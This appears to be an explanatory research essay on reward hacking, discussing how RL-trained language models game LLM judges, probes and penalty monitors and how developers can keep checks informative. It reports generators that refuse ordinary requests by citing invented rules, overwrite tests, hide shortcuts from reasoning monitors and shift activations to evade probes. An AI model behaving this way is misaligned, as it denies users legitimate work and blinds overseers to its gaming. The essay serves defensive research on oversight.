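| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Low |
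| 4B, reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The generators all learned to earn high scores from the judges they trained against. In the first four rows, the reference score ended up low, so comparing the two scores revealed the gaming. In the last two rows, both scores rose, which a developer would normally take as a sign of real improvement.

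Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading roughly 100 outputs from one of these generators. The generator refused ordinary requests by citing invented rules, then added text that approved of the refusal.

Agreement before training did not predict any of this. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than a point, and the reference could still reveal gaming of the judge with the highest agreement.

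Imitating the reference's reasoning hid the gaming. Learning from its scores was not enough, since every judge in the table had done that. The researchers also distilled 8B judges from shorter reasoning. When the judge's reasoning averaged 43 tokens, the reference's scores revealed severe gaming. The scores were higher at 200 tokens and higher still at 982, the version in the table. One explanation is that a judge that copies the reference's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so the correlation between their errors approaches 1 on the outputs the generator learns to produce.

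Another possibility is that the distilled judges were harder to fool, so the generator kept searching until it found an exploit that works on many language models. The timing fits, because the reference score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, the Llama-3.1-8B generator scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share blind spots because both come from OpenAI. The exploit was also less effective on the benchmark's harder prompts, where the same generator scored only 39.1%, and the generators built on Qwen models did less well than the Llama one.

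If copied reasoning is the cause, any capable model that did not teach the judge should work as the reference. If the exploit is general, changing the reference model may not help, and the developer needs a different kind of check.

Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. The original marking instructions already contained rules against manipulative outputs, and Liu and colleagues added more that targeted this exploit, but several attempts failed. Counting repeated phrases would probably have worked, because the generator used the same strategy throughout the outputs they read.

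### Penalising what a check finds

If training penalises whatever a working detector flags, the generator can raise its reward either by gaming less or by gaming in ways the detector misses.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

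Open gaming declined far less than the 61% figure suggests. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, a 26% increase would bring the total to 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 11 to 46, while those the model discussed would fall only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had warned of this effect in 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

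### Why accurate monitors fail as penalties

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* studied penalties more systematically. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, with ten random seeds for each experiment:

- **Programming.** The model can pass by overwriting the tests. This is tampering, but the results still show how a generator adapts to a monitor.
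- **Medical questions.** The model gets full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer, and half for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess.
- **Short biographies.** The reward depends on the number of facts, the share that are true, and overall quality. The model can score well by inventing facts.

One monitor was a probe on the generator's activations, trained on data from other tasks, and another was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. When the researchers penalized every response that the monitor flagged, most of the programming runs still ended in gaming.

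The rewards show why. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and the penalty was 3 points. Around the time gaming began to rise sharply, honest attempts passed about 35% of the time. The second row of the table gives the researchers' own estimate for a monitor that is right 90% of the time, and the other rows use the same arithmetic.

| Monitor | Average reward, honest attempt | Average reward, overwriting the tests |
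|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 3.50 |
| Catches 90% of gaming, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Catches 50% of gaming, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts | 1.25 | 2.00 |

A 90% accurate monitor makes gaming unprofitable. If the generator learns to escape it half of the time, gaming pays again.

To test whether this adaptation was the problem, the researchers built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random, so the errors had no pattern for the generator to learn. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

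When trained against the probe, the generator first found kinds of gaming that the probe already missed. Later, when gaming was common, the generator's activations also shifted so that the probe gave lower readings. When trained against the judge, the generator learned to make overwritten tests look legitimate. It put explanations after the code in 5% of gamed responses when trained without a monitor and in 29% when trained with the judge. Each such feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single trick accounts for the evasion.

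Results from three of the runs suggest that a penalty from one judge can also weaken judges not used in training, including any that a developer keeps for checking. The accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalty fell by 43%, and three judges from other developers, which had no part in training, became 30–34% less accurate. These estimates are imprecise (for one judge, the plausible range is 12–48%).

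More capable judges held up better. All four judges used as penalties had similar accuracy before training. After training with the strongest, GLM 5.1, the generator solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before judging made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

### When a penalty works

Penalties can still be worth using. For the medical and biography tasks, the researchers lowered the monitors' thresholds to flag more responses, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. With the probe, they dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. The table shows the change in the rate of gaming, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor.

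| Task | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | −22.4 | −23.2 |
| Biographies | −9 | −86.2 |

The probe did poorly on biographies because the generator's gaming didn't resemble the examples the probe was trained on. It caught 68% of the gaming in its training data but only about 30% of the gaming that emerged during the run.

Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop gaming in the programming task. Heavier penalties suppressed more of it but also increased the pressure on the generator to adapt to the monitor. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers.

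Dropping flagged responses puts less pressure on the generator than penalizing them. In the programming task, dropping them prevented the shift in activations that the probe's penalties had caused, but the generator still found gamed responses that the probe missed. When a judge flagged the responses, dropping them had no advantage over penalizing them.

Training against a check has improved results in other experiments, including those by Beigi and colleagues, who used an Auditor penalty, and He and colleagues, who used a filter for repetitive edits.

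In all these cases, the researchers measured success with something other than the check they had trained against. Without a separate measure, a developer sees only that the check flags fewer responses, which happens both when the generator stops gaming and when it learns to evade the check. A penalty on embedding outliers has the same drawback. Miao and colleagues give theoretical support for such a penalty, and it may well reduce gaming, but a low outlier count would no longer be evidence that gaming had decreased.

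A check can also weaken without visible gaming. The researchers trained another probe on outputs from three unmonitored programming runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, the models never learned to game the grader and their activations did not shift. The probe also suppressed gaming in runs with new seeds, but there the activations shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. It would therefore be less sensitive when monitoring those models than it was when tested before training.

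### Choosing between models with a check

A developer can adapt a model to a check without adding the check to the reward, by trying many versions of the model and keeping the one that scores highest on the check.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes optimisers that use one model to rewrite another's instructions and keep the version with the best score. On one set of legal documents, the judge favoured explanations containing certain keywords. The optimiser added a standard opening full of those keywords, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the model was no better at finding problems in the documents.

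In another case, the optimiser was rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and recorded a 3 out of 5 for each. Because human scores were closer to 3 than the original judge's scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken judge until a person noticed.

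Overfitting to a small set of labels is harder to spot. It probably affected the judge tuned on 15 code directories, which agreed with the labels on 80% of those but 51.9% of all 54. A judge with a true agreement rate of 52% has a 2.5% chance of matching at least 12 of 15 labels. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions with independent results, the chance that at least one does so rises to 40%. Real versions of a prompt share many mistakes, so the chance would be lower, but the developer still cannot tell luck from improvement on 15 examples.

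Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 51.9%. Engineers labelled only the original 15 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. Some of the disagreement may come from that model's mistakes.

### Early stopping and repeated runs

Stopping at the checkpoint with the best reference score is a mild form of selection. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.02, the average overestimate is 0.037. The developer can correct this by scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts. Fresh prompts won't remove a bias in the reference grader, though, and selection favours checkpoints that benefit from that bias.

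Using a reference grader for early stopping weakens it as a check less than most other uses do, as long as the developer doesn't repeat this for hundreds of runs. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints reveals at most 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) of information about the grader, while reinforcement learning can use a million of its scores.

Restarting a run whenever a check raises an alarm is risky because the gamed runs that the check misses can outnumber the honest ones. Suppose a check misses 20% of gamed runs and never flags an honest one. The developer changes something after each alarm and tries again, but nine out of ten changes fail to stop the gaming. Of 100 such attempts, 90 still game the grader, and 18 of those pass the check. All 10 honest runs also pass, so 18 of the 28 passing runs, or 64%, are gamed.

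A second check that the developer has never acted on would help. If it also misses 20% of gamed runs, and its misses are unrelated to the first check's, about 4 of the 18 would pass both checks. The share of gamed runs among those that pass would then fall from 64% to about 26%. If the developer had also been adjusting the runs to satisfy the second check, its misses would be related to the first check's, and adding it would help less.

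Held-out examples offer some protection against overfitting, but there need to be many of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends splitting the examples once, hiding the held-out part from the optimiser, and reporting only its overall pass rate. In the paper's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training examples and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. The paper takes the similarity as evidence of real improvement, but the evidence is weak because 10.5 points is only two of the 19 examples. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight examples, too few to detect anything but a large failure.

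### Graders that go out of date

A reference grader can become less accurate because the generator has changed, even if nothing has adapted to the grader. Singh, Xu and colleagues measured this with mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025). They gave judges pairs of solutions from the same model, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. The judges trained on solutions from weaker models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and then judged solutions from stronger models, which solved about 45%.

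Training three base models with three methods each produced nine judges. All nine were less accurate on solutions from stronger generators, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, even though none of the solutions were written to fool them.

Retraining on stronger solutions helped every judge. Judges trained only to imitate good verdicts gained 0.3 to 2.0 points, while those also trained to contrast good verdicts with bad ones gained 4.0 to 7.6. One of the imitation-trained judges had lost 4.1 points on the stronger solutions, and retraining recovered only 0.3 of them, so those solutions may just have been harder to judge.

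Continuing to train an existing judge on newer solutions also reduced the drop in accuracy between weaker and stronger solutions, from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9, though the researchers tested this with only one training method.

Judges also did worse on questions they had not seen during training. The largest loss was 10.2 points, and only one of 18 comparisons showed no loss. A developer who tests a judge with new answers to questions from its training will therefore overestimate how well it grades answers to new questions.

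These results make a falling reference score harder to interpret. The generator may have begun to game the training grader, or its answers may have improved beyond what the reference can judge. Human labels on a sample of recent outputs can show which has happened. They can also show whether the reference needs retraining, but a reference retrained on the current generator's outputs needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it.

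### Deciding how to use each check

Each time developers use a check in a way that influences the generator, the check's later results become less informative. They therefore need to decide before training which checks to act on and which to hold back.

| Use of the check | Cost |
|---|---|
| One audit after training, with no changes afterwards | Only the cost of grading |
| Choosing a checkpoint | The chosen checkpoint's score is slightly too high |
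| Tuning prompts or settings | The inflation grows with the number of versions tried |
| Teaching the training grader | The check may miss the same exploits, especially if the grader copied its reasoning |
| Reward or penalty | The check can no longer show whether that run is healthy, and similar checks may weaken too |

Word counts, diversity scores and outlier counts take little computation, and new versions are easy to build, so they suit frequent monitoring and early stopping. If a developer wants to penalise gaming, it's best to use one monitor for that and treat its later readings as uninformative about that run. A capable judge seems the best candidate, since weaker judges lost more accuracy in training.

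Changing the prompts for each round of checking stops the developer from selecting models that happen to do well on one set. Switching between language-model judges probably helps less, given how far evasion of one judge carried over to the others. Probes and trained judges need updating and retesting as the generator changes.

The reserved reference grader should not have labelled data for the training grader, supplied a reward or penalty, or helped to choose any settings. It needs its own prompts, which no one has used for tuning. Because one exploit can fool judges from several developers, at least one reserved check should use a different kind of evidence, such as an answer key, a laboratory test or a careful human reader. At three minutes per response, a person can read 100 responses in five hours. In a sample of that size, Liu and colleagues found the exploit that two language-model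 judges had missed.

Reserved prompts can also leak into training data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* suggests planting a few *canary cases*, test cases whose listed answer is wrong in a way that a model would not reach on its own. If the generator gives that answer, it has probably seen the answer key, and the developer should discard the whole set.

A reserved check is useful for a final audit only until the developer acts on its results. If the audit finds gaming and the developer retrains the model to fix it, a second audit with the same check provides weaker evidence than the first. A developer who expects to retrain after a failed audit therefore needs at least two reserved checks, and should leave the second unused until retraining is finished.
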